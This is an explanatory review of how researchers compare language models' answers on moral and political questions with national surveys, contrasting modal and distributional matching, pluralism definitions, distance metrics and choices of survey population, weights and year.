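# Modal and distributional matching of model values to national populations

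## A country's typical answer and its spread of opinion

Researchers compare large language models' answers to moral and political questions with national opinion surveys. Such comparisons need a standard for what counts as a match. Under modal matching, the model gives the country's modal answer, the option that the most people choose, even if they are not a majority. Under distributional matching, the model's response distribution, the share of its answers that go to each option, equals that of the country's people. Distributional matching applies what researchers call distributional pluralism. They distinguish this from steerable pluralism, in which a model reflects a group's perspective when told to, and Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers.

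The two standards can give very different results on a single question. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ask for the best way to reduce income inequality and offer four options: (A) increase the minimum wage, (B) expand access to education and job training, (C) implement a universal basic income, (D) lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. In their hypothetical survey, 55 percent of people choose A, 20 percent B, 15 percent C and 10 percent D. This split is realistic for a political question, with one clear favourite and nearly half the country choosing other options.

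### Three models and one question

Suppose three models answer this question many times. One always answers A. Another answers in the country's proportions, giving A 55% of the time, B 20%, and so on. The third picks an option at random.

A common way to compare the model's distribution of answers with the country's is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares on each option. It runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), and it equals the fraction of the model's answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match.

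- Always A: ½ (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.45
- In proportion: ½ (0 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0
- At random: ½ (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15) = 0.30

So the random model, which uses no information about the country, comes closer to it than the model that uses the country's most common answer. Scoring the models by how often they give that answer changes the ranking, and scoring them by how often they would agree with a randomly chosen citizen changes it again.

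| Model | Total variation distance | How often it gives A | Agreement with a random citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.45 | 100% | 55% |
| In proportion | 0 | 55% | 37.5% |
| At random | 0.30 | 25% | 25% |

The odd result on distance depends on how divided the country is. A model that always gives the top answer has a distance of 1 minus that answer's share. On a question where 80 percent choose A, its distance falls to 0.20, while the random model's rises to at least 0.55. With four options and only one popular answer, the two distances are equal when 62.5 percent of people choose that answer. The choice of standard matters a great deal when opinion is divided but hardly at all when there is near-consensus.

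Anyone who applies modal matching also has to decide whether to judge a model by its most frequent answer over many trials or by each answer it gives. The proportional model gives A more often than any other option, so its most frequent answer over a thousand trials matches the country's, and in that sense it meets both the modal and the distributional standard. But a person who asks it once has a 45 percent chance of getting a different answer, and only the model that always answers A gives the top answer reliably.

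Many evaluations in effect report the last column of the table. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated cross-national survey of values. She gave models a short description of a real respondent and asked them to predict that person's answer, for 10,000 pairs of respondent and question across twelve countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 52.8 percent of the time. A rule that gives each question's overall modal answer, regardless of respondent or country, was right 52.6 percent of the time. A rule that gives each country's own modal answer reached 63.2 percent, more than any of the sixteen models in the study, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the modal answers came from the same data. Neither rule produces any variation within a country, so a model could predict individuals with high accuracy and still show no spread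 of opinion. An evaluator who reports only accuracy is therefore in practice using something close to the modal standard.

Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that a model should ideally reflect the range of views in the population. They count a model that puts 99 percent on A as a failure. Its total variation distance from the population would be 0.44.

### Mode, median and mean

Much of the research on national values takes a country's typical answer to be the mean or the median rather than the mode. The mean is the arithmetic average of the answers, and the median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Both require options that have an order, so neither exists for the question about inequality.

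Take instead a statement with five ordered answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), in a polarised country:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 46% | 6% | 3% | 5% | 40% |

The mode is 1, the median is 2 and the mean is 2.87. The mean rounds to 3, an option that 3 percent of the country chose. A model that always answered 3 would score very well in a study that compared national means, but its total variation distance from the country's distribution of answers would be 0.97.

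The mode also has a weakness, because a small shift in opinion can change it sharply. If four people in a hundred changed their answer from 1 to 5, the modal answer would go from one end of the scale to the other, while the mean would move by only 0.16. In a country this evenly split, the modal answer may depend on sampling error in the survey.

In real data, too, a country's typical answer can hide a wide spread of opinion, though less starkly. One WVS item that Ziaei uses asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The most common answer overall is 1, but Kenya's mean is 3.44, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far answers lie from their mean) of 2.95. Since the lowest possible answer is only 2.44 below that mean, a standard deviation of 2.95 means that some Kenyans must have answered 7 or higher, which a reader would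 not expect from either the 1 or the 3.44.

### Studies of national averages

Much of the popular view that chatbots are culturally Western comes from a comparison of averages. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave the WVS questions to OpenAI's GPT and treated the model as another country in the comparison. Their human data covered 94,278 people in 65 nations, with 262 variables remaining after cleaning. They drew 1,000 responses from the model for each question, roughly the size of a national sample.

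A cluster analysis put GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The main test correlated each nation's average answers with GPT's across all the variables, giving one number per nation for how closely the model resembled it. The study then compared these numbers with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, meaning that the more a country differed from the United States, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble those of its people. The study describes the model's psychology as WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic).

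The headline correlation is good evidence about where a model sits among nations, but weak evidence about whether the model matches a nation's modal answer or its spread of opinion. The main analysis uses each nation's mean, so it treats a nation where everybody answers 3 the same as one that splits evenly between 1 and 5. The mean can also differ from the modal answer, and may be close to an answer that hardly anyone gives. The 1,000 responses per question would have allowed a comparison of spread, but the headline correlation does not use them that way.

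Researchers still use this approach. In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (IT Brief Australia, 2026), Atari says that his team repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results barely changed. A later study by Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, described in Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), asked several models, including GPT-4o, how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate a set of moral statements. The models' estimates of moral concern were too high for Western countries and too low for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, compared with the answers of 90,802 people. The prompt asks only about the average person in each country, so a model could answer it perfectly without capturing how divided the country is.

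### Studies of whole distributions

The other line of work began the same year with a study of the United States. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls. It compared the probabilities that nine models assigned to the answer options with the response distributions of the American public and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change. One of the newer models, text-davinci-003, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups, with more than 99 percent approval for Joe Biden. The study included a separate test of whether such a model was reproducing modal views.

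Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance instead of total variation distance because total variation distance ignores how far apart answers are on an ordered scale. Suppose that every person answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the public. The Wasserstein distance measures how many steps along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the public's, so it is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second. Total variation distance does not have this problem when the options have no order, like the four on inequality.

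Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, carried the method across borders. They collected 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, and studied one Anthropic model in three steps:

1. For each question, record the probability that the model gives to each option.
2. For each country, divide the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered the question.
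3. Score the similarity of the two distributions as 1 minus their Jensen-Shannon distance (a measure that, like total variation distance, is 0 when two distributions are identical), and average the scores over all the questions.

When the prompt didn't mention a country, the model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the model was asked how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers moved towards that country's on average, but they could still be far off on a single question. For example, 42.1 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and about 31 percent said that it is not. Asked to answer as a Russian would, the model put 73.9 percent on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5 percent on "morally acceptable". It matched neither the most common Russian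 answer nor the spread of opinion.

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging answers within a country is a simplifying assumption and that "it is unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions". Their averaging loses less information than Atari's because the second step keeps the share for every option, so a 55/45 split within a country is preserved. A similarity score can show that a model gives too little weight to a view that 40 percent of a country holds, but they leave open whether the model should express that view 40 percent of the time. Santurkar and colleagues also caution that an exact match with American opinion may not be desirable, and they offer their measures as probes, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

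Researchers have kept measuring distributions without settling that question. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the response distributions of thirteen countries on 101 WVS questions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes similar comparisons but sums the absolute differences between shares, so its figures are twice the total variation distance.

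### From written principles to preference labels

The choice of standard also matters when a model's verdicts become training data for another model. A feedback judge is a model that compares or scores other models' responses, often by written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had an assistant model write two responses to a prompt, then showed both to a judge with one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and asked which response fitted the principle better. The judge's probabilities for the two responses became a preference label. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards responses that the preference model scored highly. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude now uses the company's constitution to produce training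 data, including rankings of possible responses. The probabilities in the 2022 work were the judge's own, not the shares of any population. This difference becomes important if the public writes the principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI. Suppose 55 percent of that public would prefer one response under a given principle and 45 percent the other. A judge that follows the modal standard gives a hard label, which names a single winner. After a hundred such comparisons, the preference model is trained on a hundred wins for the same side, just as if the public were unanimous. A judge that follows the distributional standard gives a soft label of 0.55 to 0.45, which keeps the public's split in the training data. Bai and colleagues took all their harmlessness labels from the judge, so there were no human harmlessness labels to restore a minority view that the judge had left out.

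## How the two standards relate to distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism

In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed distributional, steerable and Overton pluralism as three ways to make precise the idea that a model should serve people who disagree. Distributional matching is distributional pluralism with a country as the population. Modal matching has no exact counterpart among the three. It can count as steerable pluralism, but only because the definition is loose enough that a stereotype would also qualify.

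### The three definitions

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a group of people if it is as likely as the group to give each possible response to a question. Sorensen and colleagues consider this crucial when researchers use a model to stand in for a population, for example to pilot a survey before real people take it. They also list its limits. A model that copies a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as people hold them. Someone has to choose which population the model should match, and this is hard to decide for a general chatbot. For many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how often people give each response.

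Steerable pluralism adds an attribute a, which can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. A model is steerably pluralistic if its response to x, given a, "faithfully reflects" a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. Its main use is customisation, such as a writing assistant that reflects its user's outlook or a mental health tool that follows therapeutic values. The developer has to decide which attributes to allow, since some users will ask for hateful ones. Broad attributes also encourage stereotypes of the people they describe. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that evaluators may sometimes need to test attributes in combination, such as age and religion.

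The definition of Overton pluralism takes more steps:

1. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it.
2. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may exclude some answers on other grounds, such as safety.
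3. The Overton window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. The name comes from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
4. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output contains the whole window and nothing else, or M(x) = W(x). One long response can do this by bringing all the answers together.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, where current models often pick one defensible answer and present it confidently. But the Overton window is hard to define, a badly drawn window creates false balance between strong and weak positions, and the model needs room for a long response.

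### Where the two standards fit

A steerability test can use a country as the attribute. The evaluator tells the model to answer as people in that country would, then judges whether the response reflects the country. A model that meets the modal standard passes, because the country's modal answer is consistent with the country. But other answers pass too. Sorensen and colleagues propose measuring faithfulness with human raters or with a reward model tuned to the attribute, and a rater who believes a stereotype will accept a response that fits it. In the study by Durmus and colleagues, a model misjudged Russian opinion on sex outside marriage, and it would probably have satisfied such a rater. Sorensen and colleagues recognise part of the problem, noting that people may still disagree after a model has been steered to a population, and that an evaluator may then need something like an Overton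 window.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter test, which compares the model with survey data both before and after steering:

Δ = D(default answers, country) − D(steered answers, country)

D is any measure of distance between distributions, and a positive Δ means that steering brought the model closer to the country. Δ can therefore detect a stereotype that moves the model away from the country, but a positive value is still weak evidence of a match. In the inequality example, the country splits 55/20/15/10 between a higher minimum wage (A), education and training (B), a basic income (C) and lower taxes on the wealthy (D). If a model always chooses option D by default and option C when steered, its total variation distance from the country falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Δ is then 0.05, even though 85% of people would give a different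 answer from the steered model. If the model always chooses option A when steered, Δ rises to 0.45 and the model meets the modal standard, but its answers still show none of the country's disagreement.

A model that answers for a named country and also reproduces the spread of opinion there combines steerable with distributional pluralism. Much of the cross-national work tests this combination. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for instance, uses 28,763 country-question pairs, and the target for each is the distribution of answers in the WVS or a Pew survey. Success at one kind of pluralism doesn't guarantee success at the other. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case of two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' distributions still matches the overall 50/50 split exactly, but when it is steered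 to either group, its answers are a total variation distance of 0.60 from that group's actual distribution.

### One country, three tests

The inequality question shows how much the tests differ. The threshold for the Overton window is set at 15 percent of the population, so A, B and C are in and D is out. Four models answer on behalf of the country. For steerability, a rater passes a response if it gives the one answer the rater expects from this country. One rater has read the survey and expects A, while another expects D because they think of the country as friendly to business. The figures in the distributional column are total variation distances.

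| What the model does | Steerable (rater expects A) | Steerable (rater expects D) | Distributional | Overton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | Pass | Fail | Fail (0.45) | Fail (1 of 3 views) |
| Always answers D | Fail | Pass | Fail (0.90) | Fail (0 of 3) |
| Gives one answer at a time, in the country's proportions | Passes 55% of the time | Passes 10% of the time | Pass (0) | Fail (at most 1 of 3) |
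| Presents A, B and C in every response | Fail | Fail | Fail (0.32) | Pass (3 of 3) |

None of the four passes every test. The rater who expects A is in effect applying the modal standard, and marks the proportional model wrong 45 percent of the time because it accurately reflects the country's disagreements.

Under the strict definition, the proportional model would fail the Overton test even if an evaluator pooled many of its answers. The pool would contain A, B and C, but it would also contain D, which is outside the window.

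The last model's distance of 0.32 comes from counting each of its three views as a third of an answer, which is somewhat artificial because the model gives all three rather than one. Overton pluralism depends on which answers are in the window, not on how many people hold each one, so the same response would be just as good for a country where 55 percent chose C and 15 percent chose A. A reader could not tell from the response which answer is the country's modal one.

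The result also depends on the threshold. At 10 percent, D enters the window and the last model fails because it omits D, while at 20 percent, C drops out and the model fails because it includes C. Even at 15 percent, a repeat of the survey could easily put C outside the window, since the margin of error on a 15 percent share is about two points in a random sample of 1,000 people.

### Where the kinds conflict

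If D were a harmful answer, a model that matched the country would give it to one user in ten. Sorensen and colleagues reply that a developer might mitigate this by restricting the model to a window of reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. If the developer removes D and scales up the rest proportionally, the shares become 61, 22 and 17 percent, and the model's distance from the country is 0.10. This distance always equals the share of people whose answer the developer removed.

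Excluding a harmful view therefore has little effect on how well the model matches the population when the view is rare, but a larger effect when it is common. Some harmful views are common. On the WVS question about wife-beating, Kenya's mean is possible only if at least 27 percent of respondents chose something above "never". A view with that much support is arguably reasonable under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, so the developer would need grounds other than unpopularity, such as safety, to exclude it from the Overton window. That may well be the right decision, but the developer would be overruling part of the population, and the model would no longer match the population.

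Under Overton pluralism, the model that presents A, B and C gives the same room to a view held by 55 percent of people and a view held by 15 percent. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could also state the support or the certainty for each answer, though they add that current models struggle to do this. This seems to be the best available option for a user who wants to know what people in a country think. A response that presents the three views and says that roughly 55, 20 and 15 percent of people hold them tells the reader far more than a single random answer. It is not distributional pluralism, because the model gives the same response every time. But the model would need accurate shares, so its developer would still need the survey data and a way to check the model against it.

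A random draw has the reverse problem, because a person who asks the proportional model once gets only one of A, B, C or D, with no sign that anybody disagrees. Only someone who collects many answers can see that the model matches the country. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is unwelcome where a developer needs tight control, as in customer support.

They also say that a single model may not be able to satisfy all the definitions, and that Overton and distributional pluralism, for example, may conflict. They treat the three kinds as useful in different domains. The conflict looks real for a single prompt, because a model can't both give one answer at random and present every reasonable answer. It is weaker across prompts. A model could draw one answer when a researcher asks it to act as a survey respondent and lay out the debate when a user asks for advice, and Wu and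 Bodhwani point to existing systems that pursue more than one of the objectives. The developer still has to choose a default for questions that don't indicate which behaviour the user wants.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask who decides what counts as reasonable, and object that a list of views hides the social positions of the people who hold them. They also argue that inequality shapes the distribution of opinion, so a model that copies the distribution may reproduce existing exclusions. They would tie each view to a role, such as clinician, administrator or patient advocate, and weight it by expertise and equity as well as by how common it is. They leave implementation and testing to future work. Their objections are fair, but their remedy is harder to check than distributional matching, because an evaluator can compare a 55/45 split with a survey,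 but no survey can show that a given weight for expertise is correct. Ratto and colleagues accept this and describe such weights as policy choices.

These disputes reflect a disagreement about whether developers should try to raise a model's score on any of these measures. Santurkar and colleagues were wary of doing so. Sorensen and colleagues found that most post-trained models were further from national opinion than their base models, and they argue that in many cases developers should increase pluralism as well as measure it. Wu and Bodhwani treat learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs as separate tasks, and they think a developer should say which one a given model is for.

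### Measuring Overton pluralism

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built the most direct test of Overton pluralism so far. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, balanced by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions on politics and everyday values. For each of three questions, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of its response is at least 4. The model's score is the proportion of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

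This design replaces the threshold on population share with a grouping algorithm, and small groups count fully. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5 percent held a mixed position, which a 15 percent threshold would have excluded from the window. A response that represented only these two viewpoints would score 2 out of 6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also report a score that weights each viewpoint by its share of participants. The same response would then score about 0.66.

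The eight models, all released by mid-2025, scored between 0.35 and 0.42 after adjustment for question difficulty. Only Gemma 3-27B differed significantly from the average. Pooling the best coverage from all eight would give 0.69, so on a typical question there were viewpoints that no model represented well.

The weighted results bear on the modal standard. A response that represented only the largest viewpoint on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower, and DeepSeek V3 scored slightly higher, at 0.530. These models often failed to represent even the most common view to the satisfaction of the people who held it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier, which would make an average rating of 4 harder to reach. If so, the benchmark somewhat understates how well the models represent majority views.

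They also compared their scores with an earlier study in which people rated the political slant of the same responses. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. This trade-off would be important if it were real, because a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most people's views. But the comparison covers only seven models and 15 questions, and with so few models a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

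Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, but they calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings at a time and keeping the human scores for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores they list for the political questions gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Much of the gap comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh in the human ratings and first in Gemini's predictions. The human scores are close together, so small errors can reorder the models, but the automated scores are clearly less reliable for comparing models than 0.88 suggests.

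Other researchers have identified viewpoints without running a new survey. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) splits existing discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model covers. Coverage fell when the model had information about the user's beliefs, so a test with neutral prompts may overstate how many views a real user sees. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) measures both coverage and distributional distance on the same texts, so it can show when a model includes the right views in the wrong proportions.

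Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage, the share of human views that the model presents, with validity, the share of the model's views that people hold. Most of these scores omit validity. In the inequality example, a response that listed A, B, C and D would cover the whole window, but its validity would be three quarters. The benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues measures only coverage, so a model could raise its score by adding more views, including ones that nobody supports.

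### Training for Overton pluralism

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, faced a version of this problem when they trained models to present many perspectives without being asked. They took an existing set of social situations with lists of perspectives on each, removed duplicates, and had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five distinct ones. They first trained each model on 16,000 examples of the format, a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations, in which the model wrote several responses to each prompt and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

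The score gave up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for perspectives that differed from one another, and up to 0.2 for the correct format. Coverage was the fraction of the reference perspectives that the response matched, with each reference matched at most once. When the researchers removed the reward for distinctness, coverage barely changed, but the responses kept getting longer and more repetitive. When they made the distinctness reward as large as the coverage reward, coverage on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

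The training probably helps a small model cover more views, but the evidence that it beats the best large models at representing real people is much weaker. On held-out situations, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 21.0 before training, 27.3 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 47.2 after training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a prompt. But a language model wrote the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these may lean towards the values of majority groups. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, where the viewpoints come from people, the trained model scored 0.428, up from 0.337 with prompting alone, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441. A smaller Gemini model did the rating here, so the weakness of automated scores applies to these figures too.

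This training gives every reference perspective the same credit, regardless of how many people hold it. A model could therefore score perfectly without being able to identify the most common view in any country. Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, found four eligible studies of Overton pluralism, none of which compared countries or conditioned a model on one. The participants in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study were all in the United States, but the study treats them as one general population. None of the surveyed studies tested whether a model can present the range of views that people in Kenya or Japan would consider reasonable.

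## Choosing the population and the human data to match

Modal and distributional matching both compare a model's answers with a set of human answers. The choice of people, survey, weights or year for that set can change a country's modal answer. A country may also be the wrong unit to match.

### Whose opinions count

Most national surveys cover residents. The European Social Survey (ESS), for example, aims to cover everyone aged 15 or over who lives in a private household, including non-citizens. It therefore excludes people in prisons and care homes. Citizens may be the better population if the answers need democratic authority. A developer who mainly wants to satisfy customers has reason to match users instead. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. To build Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between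 model responses, they asked their recruiter for people who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender and education.

The population has to fit the claim. Data on a model's users can show that the model reflects its users, but not that it reflects the population of Brazil. For a judge that applies principles written by members of the public, the writers are the obvious population to match, but they may be a small group, and a judge that matched their opinions perfectly could still misrepresent their country.

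### Which survey, and which questions

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses the Integrated Values Survey to cover as many countries as possible. This dataset joins the WVS to the European Values Study and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, but the joint data contain fewer questions than either survey alone.

They also had to decide which questions are about values, so they sorted the survey questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 groups about what people ought to do, such as whether to put family before leisure. They dropped questions about how the world is (whether elections are fair) and about personal habits (how often someone attends religious services). This seems sensible for a model that gives advice, because how often people in a country attend services is weak evidence of what the model should recommend.

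*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) draws on the ESS rather than the WVS because the WVS is so widely used. Its questions and published results have probably appeared in models' training data, so a model could match those results and still do badly on a new question. Choosing the ESS limited the study to 29 European countries and Israel.

A survey that covers more of the world also runs a greater risk that its questions mean different things in different places. Researchers call the property they want measurement invariance, and they usually test for it on a set of questions about the same underlying value:

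1. Configural invariance: the same questions go together in every country.
2. Metric invariance: each question is as closely tied to the underlying value in one country as in another.
3. Scalar invariance: people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in.

A fair comparison of national averages needs all three. According to research that Wightman and colleagues review, the WVS's value scales lack the first two outside advanced post-industrial democracies, while the ESS's 21 questions on basic values do better. This is a serious problem for studies like Atari and colleagues', which rank countries by how closely a model resembles them.

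Comparing a model with one country on one question is safer, but can still mislead. Suppose people in two countries hold the same views, but people in one country avoid the ends of the scale. A model that gives the same answers for both countries is right about their views but wrong about at least one country's response distribution. The usual tests can't show whether a single question means the same thing across countries, because they need several questions about the same value.

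### Which weights

Surveys reach some people more easily than others. Suppose 70 percent of graduates prefer A to B, as do 40 percent of other people. If graduates make up half the sample but only a fifth of the country, 55 percent of the sample will prefer A, but the true national figure is 46 percent and the modal answer is B.

Post-stratification weights correct for this. Here each graduate would count as 0.4 of a person and everyone else as 1.6, which restores the 46 percent. The weights can correct only for recorded characteristics, so a sample weighted to the right share of graduates may still overrepresent people who enjoy surveys.

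Another kind of weight adjusts for each country's population size. Wightman and colleagues left these weights out so that the largest countries wouldn't dominate their pooled results. The weights make no difference when matching a model to a single country.

### Which year

Fieldwork for the latest World Values Survey (WVS) wave ran mainly from 2017 to 2022, so an evaluator who uses it in 2026 is matching a model to opinions at least four years old. If one person in a hundred switches from the majority answer to the minority answer each year, a lead of 55 to 45 disappears in five years.

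Models' picture of a country also tends to be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how a country's people would divide on ten WVS indicators. Some prompts named only the country, and others also gave a year. The study placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of values, whose axes run from traditional to secular and from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. It then compared them with the real positions of 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023.

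The models estimated countries' latest surveyed positions well. Given only a country's name, they were off by 0.15 to 0.24 units on average, while the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. Accuracy varied more between countries than between models, with an average error of 0.09 units for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand.

They did much worse on change:

- When the prompt gave no year, the survey wave closest to the model's answer was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7 years older for Claude. Naming the latest survey year barely helped.
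- Ten countries had moved steadily in one direction. The models typically reproduced between 45 and 68 percent of the distance.
- Six countries had reversed direction. Across four models that makes 24 chances to reproduce a reversal, and the models managed it in four.

The result for reversals is based on few countries, but the lag and the understated movement appear in all four models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) had earlier tested models against three successive WVS waves. Daryani and colleagues note that it found the closest match in the latest wave, but only for the five countries that the models already matched well. An evaluator can check for a lag by also scoring a model against an older wave. If the older wave fits better, the model's information is stale, even if its score on the latest wave is acceptable.

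Like Atari's comparison of nations, the map uses only averages, so it can't show whether models notice when a country becomes more divided.

### How much people differ within a country

Researchers divide the variation in people's answers into a part between countries (how far national averages lie from the overall average) and a part within countries (how far people lie from their own national average). A yes/no question in two countries of equal size shows how this relates to the modal answer:

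| First country | Second country | Variation between countries | People whom each modal answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 45/55 | 1% | 45% |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 36% | 20% |
| 95/5 | 5/95 | 81% | 5% |

The two countries in the first row have opposite modal answers, yet 99 percent of the variation is within countries. Even when four-fifths of one country disagree with four-fifths of the other, nearly two-thirds of the variation is within countries.

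The cross-cultural psychologists Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, a pattern closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. They also rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Wightman and colleagues summarise Fischer and Schwartz's position as saying that values vary much more within countries than between them. Their paper, *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets that measure values in different ways, which makes it less likely that one questionnaire produced the result. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries.

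On the map that Daryani and colleagues used, one unit is the standard deviation of individual answers across the whole WVS sample. Countries lie within about 0.70 units of the centre on each axis, so national averages differ by less than individuals typically do. Countries can differ more on a single question, because each axis averages several.

Greenfield (2013) accepts the finding but doubts that it would have held decades earlier. Her theory predicts that cities, the internet and formal schooling make countries more alike but increase the differences within each country. The prediction that countries become more alike looks doubtful, since Daryani and colleagues cite survey research in which national values have diverged over the past four decades.

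Other psychologists defend using nations as the unit of analysis. Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations shape values more strongly than religions that cross borders or demographic differences within countries. The data that Agarwal and colleagues used offer some support. They trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries a person came from, using all of that person's survey answers. It was right 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

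The two findings are compatible. If a question splits 55/45 in one country and 45/55 in the other, a guess at someone's nationality from their answer is right 55 percent of the time. With 101 such questions, a guess based on the majority of a person's answers would be right about 84 percent of the time if the answers were independent. Nationality can therefore be easy to recognise from a whole questionnaire but a poor predictor of any one answer. Both matching standards work question by question, so the variation within a country matters more for them.

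### Country, education, income and religion in Europe

Wightman and colleagues tested how far nationality explains a person's agreement with a model. They put the ESS's questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and kept each model's most frequent answer. They then gave each of the 50,116 respondents an alignment score with each model. On a single question the score is

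1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

and a person's overall score is the average over the questions that all ten models answered. The researchers then tried to predict these scores from the person's country, from 15 social and demographic characteristics, and from both.

Country alone explained between 7.3 percent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in scores. The 15 characteristics together explained about as much as country or less. Country and the characteristics combined explained between 27.8 percent (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.7), so each explains some variation that the other doesn't. More than half the variation remained unexplained for every model.

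The researchers don't separate the shares for education, income and religion, but they report gaps in average scores. Scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump from master's degrees to doctorates. People who managed best on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who managed worst. The largest gap within any characteristic was 0.051, between Protestants and Muslims, and the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.0896. These differences are modest, since on a five-point question the income gap is about a fifth of a step and the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is a little under half a step.

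Sweden might score higher only because it has more of the kinds of people whom models resemble. To test this, the researchers reweighted each country's data to have roughly the same mix of characteristics, and the gaps between countries hardly changed. This is good evidence that a list of demographic groups can't replace country.

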